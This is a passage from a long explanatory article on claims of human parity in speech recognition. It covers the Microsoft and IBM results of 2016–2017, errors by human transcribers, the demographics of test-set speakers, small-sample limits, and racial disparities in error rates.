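Saon and colleagues traced the CallHome gap to omissions. Both companies listed the ten words their transcribers most often left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, "and" 59 times and "it" 48 times, compared with 20, 18 and 15 times for IBM's. The ten most frequent omissions total 444 for Microsoft's transcribers and 135 for IBM's best. That difference accounts for about 1.4 percentage points of error, or roughly a third of the gap between 11.3% and 6.8%. Microsoft's transcribers also left out 41 backchannels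 such as "uh-huh", which do not appear in IBM's top ten.

These lists are short, and the test has only about 43,000 words. Zayats and colleagues studied the same tendency on 1.3 million words of Switchboard that have two sets of transcripts, an earlier version that linguists had annotated for grammar and disfluencies and a careful revision from Mississippi State University. Treating the revision as correct, they found a 5% error rate in the earlier version, and about half of the errors were substitutions. The Mississippi State team had estimated that the revision reduced errors from roughly 10% to 2%. The estimates differ partly because Zayats and colleagues did not count some differences of convention as errors.

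People generally missed a word about as often as its frequency would predict, but they missed word fragments at a higher rate than other words of similar frequency. The revised transcripts contain about two and a half times as many fragments as the originals. "Uh" was also easier to miss than "um", which transcribers rarely left out but often replaced with something else.

Many errors occurred where speakers interrupted themselves. In one call the earlier transcript has "and also the whole whole thing", while the speaker had said "and also the whole the whole thing". To measure this, Zayats and colleagues compared how common each kind of disfluency is among the missed words with how common it is in the speech overall:

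log [ P(disfluency type | missed word) / P(disfluency type) ]

The value is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if people miss such words unusually often. For words that transcribers left out, it was 0.70 in self-corrections, 0.61 in repetitions and −0.19 in fluent speech. The counts cover only the part of the disfluency that the speaker abandons, such as the first "the whole" in the example.

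A transcriber who misses a word may still notice the disfluency, as when someone writes "I I" for "I I I". But in 453 sentences that the researchers annotated by hand, the earlier transcribers had marked only 72% of the points where a speaker broke off.

In the test of 2000, leaving out a repeated word counts as an error, though leaving out an "um" does not. So some of the missing "I"s and "and"s in the Microsoft transcripts are probably repetitions that a transcriber skipped without noticing. Mansfield and colleagues found that Microsoft's transcribers missed 8% of conversational words, such as fillers, backchannels and "well", on Switchboard, and more than 13% on CallHome. The words people added were often an "a" or "the" that made the sentence more grammatical. Both habits raise the word error rate, though they suit a reader who wants to know what the caller meant.

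Such omissions also affect the reference transcripts. AssemblyAI, a company that sells speech recognition, reported in 2026 that most of the errors counted against its Universal-3 Pro model were correct transcriptions of words missing from the human reference. This happened mainly in difficult audio, with noise, accents, fast talkers or overlapping speech. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits what independent researchers have found about the words people skip.

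### How much effort should count

Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM probed the limits of human accuracy more thoroughly, but add that those limits could move further if more transcribers worked on each call or conferred about disagreements. Lippmann describes an older test with sentences from business news, in which 15 individual listeners averaged 1.9% errors. A majority vote among three listeners reduced this to 0.5%, mainly by removing lapses of attention.

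A transcript combined by vote from several people is arguably a fairer comparison for Microsoft's recogniser, which also combined the outputs of several models. IBM had transcripts from three people, but no one published a combined version.

Human error rates also depend on the listener's background. In another test that Lippmann reviews, native English speakers had an error rate of 2.6% on newspaper sentences read aloud, while Dutch listeners had 7.4% on the same sentences. A recogniser with a 5% error rate would beat the Dutch listeners but not the native speakers.

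Microsoft's vendor shows what a customer gets from an ordinary professional service, the right comparison for a firm deciding whether to replace that service with software. IBM's best transcriber comes closer to showing how accurately a skilled person can transcribe the recordings, which is what most people would understand by human performance. Even that result is not a fixed limit. Cheaper services, such as the "first draft" one that Faria and colleagues tested, can be far worse than Microsoft's vendor.

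Anyone claiming human parity therefore has to specify who the human transcribers were, how long they worked, what they could hear and how their transcripts were scored. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, which was lower than the rates of Microsoft's transcription vendor and of IBM's transcriber 1 before a colleague checked the transcripts. It was higher than the rates of all three IBM transcribers after that check.

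## The human-parity claims of 2016 and 2017

Microsoft announced human parity in October 2016. IBM denied in March 2017 that any system had reached it. In August 2017 Microsoft announced parity again, after comparing a better system with IBM's stricter human figure. The companies tested on the same phone calls and used similar methods, so much of the disagreement was about which people to compare the machine with.

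### Three announcements in ten months

Microsoft's *Historic Achievement*, a blog post from October 2016, reported that the system's error rate on the Switchboard calls was 5.9%, down from 6.3% a month earlier and about equal to the rate of the professional transcribers. "We've reached human parity," said Xuedong Huang, the company's chief speech scientist. The February 2017 revision of the paper by Xiong and colleagues reports slightly lower error rates for the system than for the transcribers on both halves of the test, with 5.8% against 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.0% against 11.3% on CallHome.

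News sites reported the result without its conditions. The headlines included The Next Web's *Microsoft’s speech recognition is now just as accurate as humans* (2016), Futurism's *Microsoft’s Speech Recognition Tech Is Officially as Accurate as Humans* and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft says its speech recognition AI is a match for any human* (2016). The experiment showed only that, on 40 calls between speakers of American English, a research system made about as many errors as one vendor's routine two-person transcription process. IBM's transcribers soon did better on the same calls.

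Microsoft's post opened with a claim nearly as broad as the headlines, describing a technology that recognises the words in a conversation as well as a person does. According to the same post, the researchers still wanted the system to cope with background noise, tell several speakers apart, and work for a wide variety of voices "regardless of age, accent or ability". The linguistics blog Language Log, in *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016), welcomed an "important and impressive milestone" but pointed out that harder tasks remained and that some errors matter more than others.

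In March 2017 Saon and colleagues at IBM reported error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome. Both were lower than the rates of Microsoft's system and its human transcribers, so by Microsoft's standard IBM could have claimed parity too. But IBM had hired its own transcribers, and the best of them reached 5.1% and 6.8%. The researchers concluded that parity was within reach on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. IBM's press release (2017) announced an industry record and quoted the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, who warned that standard benchmarks do not always reveal the variations and complexities of real data.

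In August, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. The team left CallHome, the half of the test on which people had the larger lead, to future work.

| Date | System | Switchboard WER (%) | CallHome WER (%) | Human WER used for comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
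| October 2016 (revised February 2017) | Microsoft | 5.8 | 11.0 | 5.9 and 11.3 |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5 | 10.3 | 5.1 and 6.8 |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1 | not reported | 5.1 |

In its August announcement, Microsoft again listed unsolved problems: noisy rooms with distant microphones, accented speech, and speaking styles and languages with little training data. Soon afterwards, *The CAPIO 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* reported 5.0% on Switchboard, 0.1 percentage points below IBM's human figure, and claimed to surpass human parity.

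By then Microsoft's researchers had softened the original claim. In the journal version of the 2016 paper, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2017) changed "Achieving" in the title to "Towards", making it *Towards Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They said their human error rate reflected a level of effort typical of commercial transcription, and that transcribers could put in more or less. Their conclusion covers only conversations between strangers, and only systems with plenty of training data of the same kind.

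### How the systems worked

Microsoft's 2016 system combined several acoustic networks, and its accuracy came from methods that each removed some of the errors. The table shows the results for one network, a 49-layer design named ResNet that scans the sound with small filters, at each step that Xiong and colleagues measured.

| Step added | Switchboard WER (%) | CallHome WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet alone | 11.1 | 17.5 |
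| Speaker vector | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| Sequence training | 8.6 | 15.2 |
| Larger word-count language model | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Neural language models | 6.6 | 12.5 |
| Vote among several networks | 5.8 | 11.0 |

A speaker vector is a list of 100 numbers that summarises a voice. The system computes it from everything one person says during the call and feeds it to the network, which can then adjust to that voice. The system needs no earlier recordings of the person.

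Sequence training changes the goal of learning. In ordinary training, the network learns to label each slice of sound correctly. Sequence training instead raises the probability of the whole correct transcript relative to its competitors, by maximising

log [ P(w) P(a | w) / Σ P(w′) P(a | w′) ]

where a is the audio, w the correct word sequence, and the sum runs over all word sequences the system could produce. A network can therefore gain by making a tempting wrong sentence less probable.

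The language models brought the largest gain. The baseline relied on counts of sequences of up to four words. Adding a neural language model trained on telephone transcripts lowered the error rate on Switchboard from 8.6% to 7.6%. Web text and a few refinements lowered it to 7.3%. Models that processed each sentence from last word to first then reduced it to 6.9%, and an LSTM, a type of network with a longer memory, reduced it to 6.6%.

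For the vote, a program lines up the candidate transcripts from all the networks and picks the most probable word at each position. Voting helps because networks with different structures make different mistakes. No single network in the vote had an error rate below 6.6% on Switchboard.

The amount of training data mattered as much as any of these methods. A ResNet trained on 300 hours, with the best language models, had error rates of 7.7% on Switchboard and 17.0% on CallHome. Training on 2,000 hours reduced them to 6.6% and 12.5%. The drop was four times as large on CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives, although almost none of the added recordings were of that kind.

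This research system was too slow to transcribe a live call on a single computer like the one Microsoft used for testing. On that computer, most of the networks took 1.2 to 1.4 times the length of a recording to transcribe it, not counting the time for the neural language models and the vote.

IBM took a similar approach. Its three networks had error rates of 7.2% to 7.6% on Switchboard, and merging their scores lowered this to 6.7%. A stronger conventional language model brought it to 6.1%, and five neural ones to 5.5%. Whereas speaker vectors add information about the speaker, another IBM method tried to remove it. During training, a second network predicted the speaker's vector from the main network's internal signals, and the procedure adjusted the main network to make this prediction harder. This reduced the error rate by only 0.1 points on Switchboard and 0.2 on CallHome.

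For the August 2017 system, Microsoft added another type of acoustic network, expanded the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000, and added language models that used everything both speakers had said so far. The second comparison was more even in this respect, because IBM's human transcribers also had the earlier conversation as context, while those of 2016 did not. In a test with one such model, however, the conversation history lowered the error rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

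Voting brought this system's word error rate to 5.2%, and a penalty on backchannels such as "uh-huh" lowered it to 5.1%. The 2016 recogniser had often written backchannels in place of hesitations. The researchers set the size of the penalty using other recordings, but they had found this error in the same calls they used to measure the 5.1%.

### How firm the tie was

In 2016, Microsoft's system made only about 20 fewer word errors than its transcribers on Switchboard and 65 fewer on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo applied three significance tests and found no significant difference with any of them. One was the matched-pairs test, which divides the calls into segments, compares the two transcripts' error counts in each, and tests whether the average difference is too large to be due to chance.

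This result is consistent with parity but does not establish it. A test may find no difference because it has too few recordings, and each half of this one has only 40 speakers. To show that two error rates are practically equal, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest gap they would tolerate and then show that the true gap is smaller. Microsoft did not report such a test.

Whether a system reaches parity depends more on which people it is compared with than on the statistics. On Switchboard, IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, and the least accurate of the company's three transcribers had 5.6%. If IBM had used that person as the standard, it could have announced parity on that half of the test. On CallHome, the system would still have fallen short, with an error rate of 10.3% against 7.8% for the same transcriber.

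### Equal averages, different errors

Xiong and colleagues also split the 2016 error rates into the three kinds of error. The machine's totals in this breakdown are 0.1 percentage points higher than in the headline result, probably because the breakdown comes from a slightly earlier run.

| Errors per 100 reference words | Switchboard, machine | Switchboard, people | CallHome, machine | CallHome, people |
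|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutions | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.5 | 4.1 |
| Deletions | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Insertions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Total | 5.9 | 5.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

On CallHome, the transcribers and the machine had nearly the same error rate but made different kinds of errors. The transcribers left out twice as many words as the machine, which wrote many more wrong ones. Substitutions and insertions together came to 4.8% for the transcribers and 7.9% for the machine. If the transcribers had left out only as many words as the machine and made the same other errors, their error rate would have been about 8%. IBM's best transcriber, who left out far fewer words, had an error rate of 6.8%. Microsoft's parity on CallHome therefore depended on how many words its vendor's transcribers left out.

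Mansfield and colleagues rescored the same transcripts and found that the contrast between omitted and wrong words was statistically significant on both halves of the test, even though the machine's 6.9% error rate on Switchboard almost equalled the human rate. They also broke the errors down by type of word.

The gaps were wider on CallHome, the calls between friends and family. The machine was 23% less likely than people to drop a function word such as "the" on Switchboard and 40% less likely on CallHome. It did worse than people on content words, such as nouns and verbs. On CallHome it was 80% more likely to get one wrong and about three times as likely to insert one nobody had said. In one case it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise".

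The researchers also measured how predictable the wrong words were, using a quantity called surprisal:

H(w) = −log₂ p(w | the words before it)

Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model. When people or the machine replaced a word with a wrong one, the wrong word's surprisal was lower on average than that of the word the speaker had said, by 0.38 for the machine and 0.23 for people. The machine's larger difference may be partly due to the measurement, because the language model that calculated surprisal resembles the one inside the recogniser. It still suggests that the machine relies more than people do on what speakers usually say, which would put anyone who says something unusual at a disadvantage.

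Mansfield and colleagues conclude that equal error rates may not be enough for a machine that takes part in conversation. Listeners react to an "um" or an "uh-huh" even if they would never write it down, so human transcripts leave out some of what people hear. A spoken dialogue system would have to get these cues from its transcript, and may therefore need to transcribe better than people do.

### Difficult callers and a guessing game

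Stolcke and Droppo calculated the error rates of the machine and the human transcribers for each speaker in the test. The two rates had a correlation of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. Callers who were hard for people to transcribe thus tended to be hard for the machine too, whether because of the voice, the topic or the telephone line.

Two CallHome speakers stood out, with machine error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Each was a second person on one end of a call, where somebody else did most of the talking. The recogniser treated each end of the line as a single voice, so it calculated one speaker vector for both people. Without these two speakers, the correlation on CallHome rises to 0.80, so people evidently had less trouble with them than the machine did. They barely affect the 11.0% average because they said so little.

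Error rates varied widely even among the remaining callers. The machine's error rate on CallHome averaged 11.8% per speaker, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so the error rate for a caller one standard deviation above the average was about 18%. Human transcribers averaged 12.7%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. The correlations apply to callers of this kind and cannot show whether people and machines would still make more errors on the same speakers if some had dysarthria or a strong foreign accent.

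Stolcke and Droppo also turned the comparison into a game, which they ran for four days at a 2017 conference on speech and signal processing in New Orleans. Players saw the reference transcript of an utterance next to the human and machine transcripts and guessed which of the two was the human's. They were right in 188 of 353 rounds (53%), which is not significantly better than chance.

Most players had some background in speech processing, which makes the result more impressive, but the game was informal. Players saw one utterance at a time and did not hear the recordings. With 353 rounds, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 58%. Mansfield and colleagues later found clear patterns in the same transcripts by counting thousands of errors, which players could not do from a single utterance.

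### Familiar speakers and the later record

Saon and colleagues at IBM also objected that the machine's scores on the Switchboard half were "deceptively good" because most of its speakers are also in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo attributed the overlap to an oversight in the selection of the test calls, and replied that the four speakers who were not in the training data were harder for people too.

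Other recordings offer a better check than those four speakers. Saon and colleagues also tested their system on four sets of telephone speech that, they noted, researchers had not used for more than ten years. The system's error rate averaged around 8% over all six sets, which they called a more realistic level of performance.

Those other calls might be harder, so the comparison also needs human error rates. *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) gives them for three of the four sets, along with a newer IBM system's results. All figures in the table are word error rates in per cent.

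| Test set | People | IBM system, 2017 | IBM system, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| CallHome, 2000 | 6.8 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Telephone test of 2002 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Telephone test of 2003 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.2 (Switchboard calls), 5.9 (Fisher calls) |
| Telephone test of 2004 | 4.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 |

In 2017 IBM's system was 0.4 points behind people on the Switchboard test of 2000 and 2.3 to 3.5 points behind on every other set. The gap was thus smallest on the one test on which Microsoft announced parity that August. The reason may be the familiar speakers, the years developers had spent improving their systems on the same 20 calls, or both. The smaller gap weakens Stolcke and Droppo's reply, although it does not show how much of the machines' advantage on that test came from the speakers.

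The 2021 system's 4.3% error rate was a new record for Switchboard and clearly below IBM's figure for human transcribers. Tüske and colleagues did not claim superhuman performance because most of the test speakers appear in the training data, the team had tuned the system's settings on the test itself, and the human error rate may have been overestimated. On CallHome the system matched IBM's best transcriber, and on the tests of 2002 to 2004 it still made slightly to clearly more errors than people.

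Speech recognisers had still improved greatly. The record came from a vote among four networks, but the best single network had error rates of 4.5% on Switchboard and 7.3% on CallHome, well below those of Microsoft's full 2016 combination. With only 300 hours of training data, a vote among three networks reached 5.0% and 10.0%, also better than Microsoft's 2016 system with 2,000 hours. At this level, flaws in the reference transcripts and scoring rules matter as much as the recogniser. Faria and colleagues reduced an IBM system's error rate on Switchboard to 2.3% by fixing those flaws.

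### Parity claims in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite the old human error rates. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) gives 5.8% as the rate that human transcribers can reach on both read and spontaneous speech, although IBM's best transcriber did better on telephone calls in 2017.

In July 2026 AssemblyAI advertised its Universal-3.5 Pro Realtime model as the only one in the "Human Parity Zone" of a leaderboard by Coval, a company that tests voice software. To enter the zone, a model has to match people on both accuracy and speed. The accuracy threshold is a word error rate of 2–4%, which AssemblyAI describes as the rate of professional transcribers under optimal conditions. The speed threshold is about 200 milliseconds, the typical pause before a person replies in conversation.

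In 2016 and 2017, Microsoft and IBM compared their systems with people they had paid to transcribe the same test calls, whereas the 2–4% is a general figure for good conditions. A recogniser with 6% errors on the CallHome calls would fall outside the zone even though it would make fewer errors than every transcriber IBM hired. Including speed makes sense because voice assistants have to answer promptly, but a model's place in the zone is weak evidence of how it would compare with a person listening to the same difficult recording.

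Microsoft AI's publicity piece *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports that its model ranks first against competitors across 60 languages on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud. Read speech is much easier to recognise than conversation. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system has an error rate of about 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech, depending on the dataset. The upper end of that range is close to the error rate of Microsoft's system on CallHome in 2016, though the recordings are different.

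Researchers have compared speech recognition systems with human listeners on impaired speech, but on a much smaller scale. In *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026), a system adapted to one Czech speaker made fewer errors than the speaker's assistants did on average, but more than the best assistant did.

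## Who speaks in the test sets

The error rates in the parity claims come from a small group of callers. Saon and colleagues count 40 speakers and 2.1 hours of speech in the Switchboard half of the 2000 test, and another 40 speakers and 1.6 hours in the CallHome half. Each person speaks for two to three minutes on average, or roughly 540 words.

The published recordings are longer, about 11 hours according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *2000 HUB5 English Evaluation Speech* (2002). Most of the difference probably comes from CallHome, because its calls lasted up to 30 minutes and transcribers covered only a five-minute stretch of each evaluation call.

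### The Switchboard volunteers

Nearly all the Switchboard test speakers also appear in the main Switchboard collection, so the collection's manual, distributed by the Linguistic Data Consortium, is a reasonable guide to who they were. According to the manual, Texas Instruments wanted callers "broadly representative" of adult speakers of American English between 20 and 60.

To recruit speakers, the company posted a notice on its internal electronic news service, which drew about 200 employees. Others came from DARPA contractors, government agencies and speech research institutions, and a posting on national electronic bulletin boards brought several hundred replies. The organisers also urged applicants to invite people they knew. In total, 670 people registered and 542 took part in at least one published call, most of them paid $5 a call.

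The organisers expected a bias towards educated and better-off people and considered it inevitable. The manual's counts confirm the bias in education:

| Characteristic | Number of callers |
|---|---|
| Sex | 292 men, 239 women |
| Age | 140 in their twenties, 179 in their thirties, 112 in their forties, 87 in their fifties, 13 in their sixties |
| Education | 14 below high school, 39 below college, 309 college, 176 beyond college, 4 unknown |
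| Dialect area | South Midland 155, Western 85, North Midland 77, Northern 75, Southern 56, New York City 33, mixed 26, New England 21 |

About nine in ten callers had a college education, when only about one American adult in five had a degree. Even if some callers had not finished college, the gap is very large.

More women than men volunteered after every public announcement, so the organisers posted notices asking only for men to balance the numbers, and ended up with too many men. The sign-up sheet in the manual dates from when they were recruiting only men, so it lists being male as a requirement.

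Dialect was harder to control. South Midland callers are heavily over-represented because so many employees, relatives and local residents signed up. The dialect labels are also rough, because the organisers assigned them by asking where each person had spent the first ten years of life and finding that place on a wall map of dialect areas. According to the manual, this has limited value for predicting how someone speaks.

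Callers also needed American English as their first language, a touch-tone telephone and the ability to talk comfortably with strangers. The form had no questions about race, speech or hearing, so the rules did not exclude people with speech disabilities, but the records do not identify them. Few probably applied, because participants had to talk with a stranger for at least five minutes on a recorded line for $5, which many people who stutter would find unappealing.

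Transcribers rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for difficulty, partly to flag callers who were soft-spoken or mumbled. They could also add remarks, such as that a caller had a head cold. A researcher might use these ratings and remarks to find an unusual voice, but would still have to listen to learn why it was hard to follow.

### The CallHome families

The CallHome organisers recruited only half of their speakers, the callers, who each chose whom to ring. According to Canavan and colleagues, the consortium found 200 callers through the internet, advertisements and personal contacts. Each placed a free long-distance call through an automatic operator and received $20.

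As a result, callers gave their own age and education, but the people they called did not. The records for those people contain only what an auditor noted after listening, such as sex, accent and estimated age. The main documentation describes no check for speech or hearing conditions.

Recruitment also depended on social ties, since the consortium wanted Americans who would phone other Americans abroad. In 12 cases the same speaker appeared in more than one conversation, usually because two callers knew the same person overseas. The consortium discovered this only after transcribing the calls. People with close friends or relatives in other countries probably also differ from the average American in income and education, though the published tables are not enough to confirm this.

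Those tables may not cover the people in the 2000 test. They describe the 120 published calls, and the consortium has withheld another 80 evaluation calls for future use.

Mansfield and colleagues warn that collections such as Switchboard are free of noise and "not representative of current US demographics".

### African American speakers

The Switchboard form didn't ask about race, so nobody can tell from the records how many callers were African American. Joshua Martin approached the problem through grammar in *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language* (2021). Many African Americans, though not all, use an uninflected "be" for things that happen regularly. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then.

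Martin searched for this habitual "be" in the transcripts of four collections that developers use to train and test recognisers: Switchboard, Fisher, and two sets of read speech, TIMIT and LibriSpeech. Martin compared them with the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews. Habitual "be" was far rarer in all four than in CORAAL, occurred in far fewer transcripts, and had a narrower range of words around it.

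This is good evidence that recognisers built from those collections were trained on little African American English, but weaker evidence that few of the speakers were African American. Someone who says "I be" at home may avoid it when discussing the federal budget with a stranger, and people who read sentences aloud can only use the grammar on the page. The scarcity in Switchboard and Fisher could therefore reflect who the speakers were, how formally they spoke, or both. The effect on a recogniser is much the same, because its language model learns that "I be in" is improbable.

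Researchers planned CORAAL around the speakers they wanted to study. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) describes 222 main speakers and about 159.5 hours of speech in eight parts, recorded in different places and periods. The collectors sorted speakers by gender and age in every part, and by social class in some. The study could draw on 113 men and 110 women, which is enough to compare groups within the African American population. The Switchboard half of the 2000 test, by comparison, has 40 speakers in total, from all backgrounds.

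### What 40 speakers can reveal

Even a perfectly random choice of callers would not have solved the problem. Suppose 1% of people have a condition that makes their speech hard to recognise. The probability that a random group of 40 includes none of them is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

so two tests out of three would contain nobody with the condition. The chance of having two or more such speakers is about 6%. If the condition affects one person in a thousand, 96 tests in 100 would miss it. A collector who wants a 95% chance of recording at least one person from the 1% group needs 299 random speakers.

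Now suppose that one of the 40 does have the condition. The recogniser has an error rate of 50% for this person and 5% for everyone else. The average over speakers is

(39 × 5 + 1 × 50) / 40 ≈ 6.1%

The one badly served speaker adds 1.1 points to the 5% average error rate, about as much as a slightly harder set of ordinary callers could add by chance. The Microsoft system's error rates for individual CallHome callers had a standard deviation of 6.1 points, so an average over 40 such callers has a standard error of 6.1/√40, or about one point.

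A larger sample is more likely to include the group, but the group's errors still barely change the average. With 10,000 random speakers, about 100 would have the condition, and the average would be 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 50, or 5.45%, which is closer to 5% than before. The failure shows only if those 100 people are scored separately.

Treating the volunteers as a random sample is also generous, because they found the project through a company news service. Parkinson's disease usually begins after age 60, and the Switchboard manual lists 13 callers in their sixties and none older.

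About 12% of Americans were Black in 1990, so 40 random Americans would have included about five Black speakers, with less than a 1% chance of including none. If the test has very few Black speakers, recruitment is a more likely reason than chance. But even five is far fewer than the 35 or so per group in Herron and colleagues' calculation. A random sample would need almost 300 people to include 35 from a group that makes up 12% of the population, and 3,500 if the group makes up 1%.

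Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, argue that data should be balanced across groups. Small groups remain small in a sample that matches the population. Recordings from a company's own customers may not even match the population. Markl and McNulty cite a 2021 survey in which 85% of US residents owned a smartphone, with considerable gaps in ownership between age groups and social classes.

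### Today's leaderboards

Public rankings now use many more speakers and kinds of recording than the 2000 test. The 2025 Open ASR Leaderboard includes several English collections. LibriSpeech contains audiobooks read by volunteers, TED-LIUM contains TED talks, and VoxPopuli contains speeches from the European Parliament. SPGISpeech and Earnings-22 contain company earnings calls, and AMI contains meetings, many of them staged for the recording. GigaSpeech combines audiobooks, podcasts and online videos.

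Most of these people are used to speaking in public or prepared what they were going to say. Of the recordings on this list, the meetings are most like the CallHome conversations, but the participants were talking at work rather than with family.

LibriSpeech also shows how a selection method can unintentionally remove difficult voices. Its developers ran an existing recogniser over the recordings and ranked the readers by error rate. They labelled the half with lower error rates "clean" and the rest "other", and drew separate test sets from each. The "clean" test set has 20 men and 20 women, the same number of speakers as each half of the 2000 test, and the existing recogniser had already transcribed all 40 comparatively well. The "other" set is harder, but its speakers also volunteered to read books to the public.

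Coverage of accents is better. Many of the AMI participants are not native speakers of English, and Earnings-22 uses calls from companies around the world to cover a wide range of accents. Its regional labels refer to the company's home country, however, so an Indian analyst on a German company's call counts as German.

None of these collections has labels for speech disabilities. The leaderboard publishes a separate error rate for each collection, so readers can compare accuracy on audiobooks and meetings, but can't see whether accuracy differs for people who stutter. Atypical speech has its own tests, such as the Speech Accessibility Project's competition with 100 test speakers, but a developer can lead the general ranking without entering any of them.

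### Scoring by group and by worst-served speaker

Reporting results by group is an old practice. NIST broke down the March 2000 results by speaker, by sex and by half of the test, but by no other characteristic of the callers. It could hardly have broken them down by race or disability, because the collectors had not asked about either.

Group scores therefore depend on what information was recorded about the speakers. Markl and McNulty describe HireVue, whose software screens job applicants. An independent audit reported that HireVue had balanced its training data by race, gender, region and job title, but nobody had studied whether accent affected the results for first- and second-language speakers of English.

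A difference between groups can also have a cause that the group labels don't suggest. Markl and McNulty discuss a 2005 study by Adda-Decker and Lamel, which found that recognisers did better on women than on men in English broadcast news. In those recordings, women were more often newsreaders and interviewers, who speak formally, while men were more often interviewees, who hesitate, repeat themselves and shorten their words. Adda-Decker and Lamel also thought that men in general used more non-standard speech. Reporting one result for men and one for women would not have separated these two explanations. Testers would need to match the groups by type of speech, or at least publish what each group was doing in the recordings.

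Testers can avoid the need for labels by calculating an error rate for each person and reporting the average for, say, the worst tenth. In the example with 40 callers, the worst four have an average error rate of (50 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4, or about 16%, compared with 5% for a recogniser that serves everybody equally well. Speakers do not have to disclose a medical condition. Testers need to know only which recordings come from the same person, though for podcasts and online videos they often lack even that information.

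A high error rate alone does not show its cause, though. The two CallHome speakers who shared one end of a call with somebody else would have had the highest error rates on any list, but their speech may have been ordinary. Testers would have to listen to the recordings before drawing conclusions, which is feasible for four people but tedious for four hundred.

Neither method can find a failure among people who are missing from the test. To include a group that makes up 1% of people, testers have to recruit speakers from it, as the Speech Accessibility Project did.

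### A test for engineers

A defender of the 2000 test can reply that nobody chose those calls to represent the American public. The stated goals of the evaluation series that produced it were to explore new ideas in recognising conversational speech, build technology on them, and measure how well that technology performed. For this purpose, the most important requirement is that all systems are tested on the same recordings under the same rules.

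The series worked well in this role. In the autumn 1997 evaluation, ISIP lists error rates above 50% on the CallHome calls for all six participating sites, and the best overall error rate was 44.9%. By March 2000 the best single system had an overall error rate of 25.4%. The two evaluations used different calls, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a drop of that size is clear progress whatever the callers' education or dialect.

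The reply is a much weaker defence of the parity claims. Microsoft compared its system with people as well as with earlier systems, and a reader would assume the claim also applied to callers outside the sample.

Even a comparison between two systems can depend on which callers are in the test. Suppose system A has an error rate of 4.5% for 99% of the public and 60% for the remaining 1%, while system B has 5% for everyone. A would come first in a test with 40 typical callers, by half a percentage point, which is about the size of the gap between the Microsoft and IBM systems on CallHome. Across the whole public, A's average would be 5.06% and B's 5%. Developers who chose A because of the test would have a product that was slightly worse on average and nearly unusable for 1% of customers.

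## Error rates for accents and dialects

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those versions are long out of date, but the researchers also investigated the cause of the gap, and most later work builds on their explanation.

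### Five commercial services in 2020

Linguists had recorded the interviews to study how people speak. The Black speakers came from Princeville, a rural town in North Carolina, from Washington, DC, and from Rochester, New York. Their interviews are in CORAAL, the collection of African American speech that Martin compared with Switchboard. The white speakers came from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County and were interviewed for the Voices of California project.

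Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee talks. A statistical model estimated how likely each speaker was to be Black from the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length, and the researchers paired snippets from Black and white speakers that had almost the same estimate. The matched set has 2,141 snippets per group, 19.8 hours in total, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The matching rules out age and gender as explanations of the gap in error rates, but not region, topic or recording equipment.

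Microsoft's service was the most accurate, with average error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%, but its error rate for white speakers was still lower than Microsoft's for Black speakers.

Averaged over the five services, the error rate was above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets. Black men had the highest average error rate, 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The median snippet had an error rate of 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington and 20% in Rochester, compared with 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County.

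The services transcribed Black speakers in Rochester about as accurately as white speakers in Sacramento. To measure dialect density, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three eastern sites, counted the features of African American English and divided by the number of words. "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five such features in 13 words, including "done" for a completed action and the missing plural ending on "name", which gives a density of 0.38. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the error rates followed the same order. The services apparently had trouble with the dialect, which some Black speakers use a lot and others hardly at all.

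### Pronunciation and grammar

A dialect can cause errors through the acoustic model or the language model. If someone says "tes'" for "test", the sound fits the word less well. If someone says "he a pastor", the sound may be clear, but the wording is rare in the language model's training text, so the system may transcribe it as "he's a pastor". Both kinds of error can still occur in today's single-network systems, but they are harder to tell apart.

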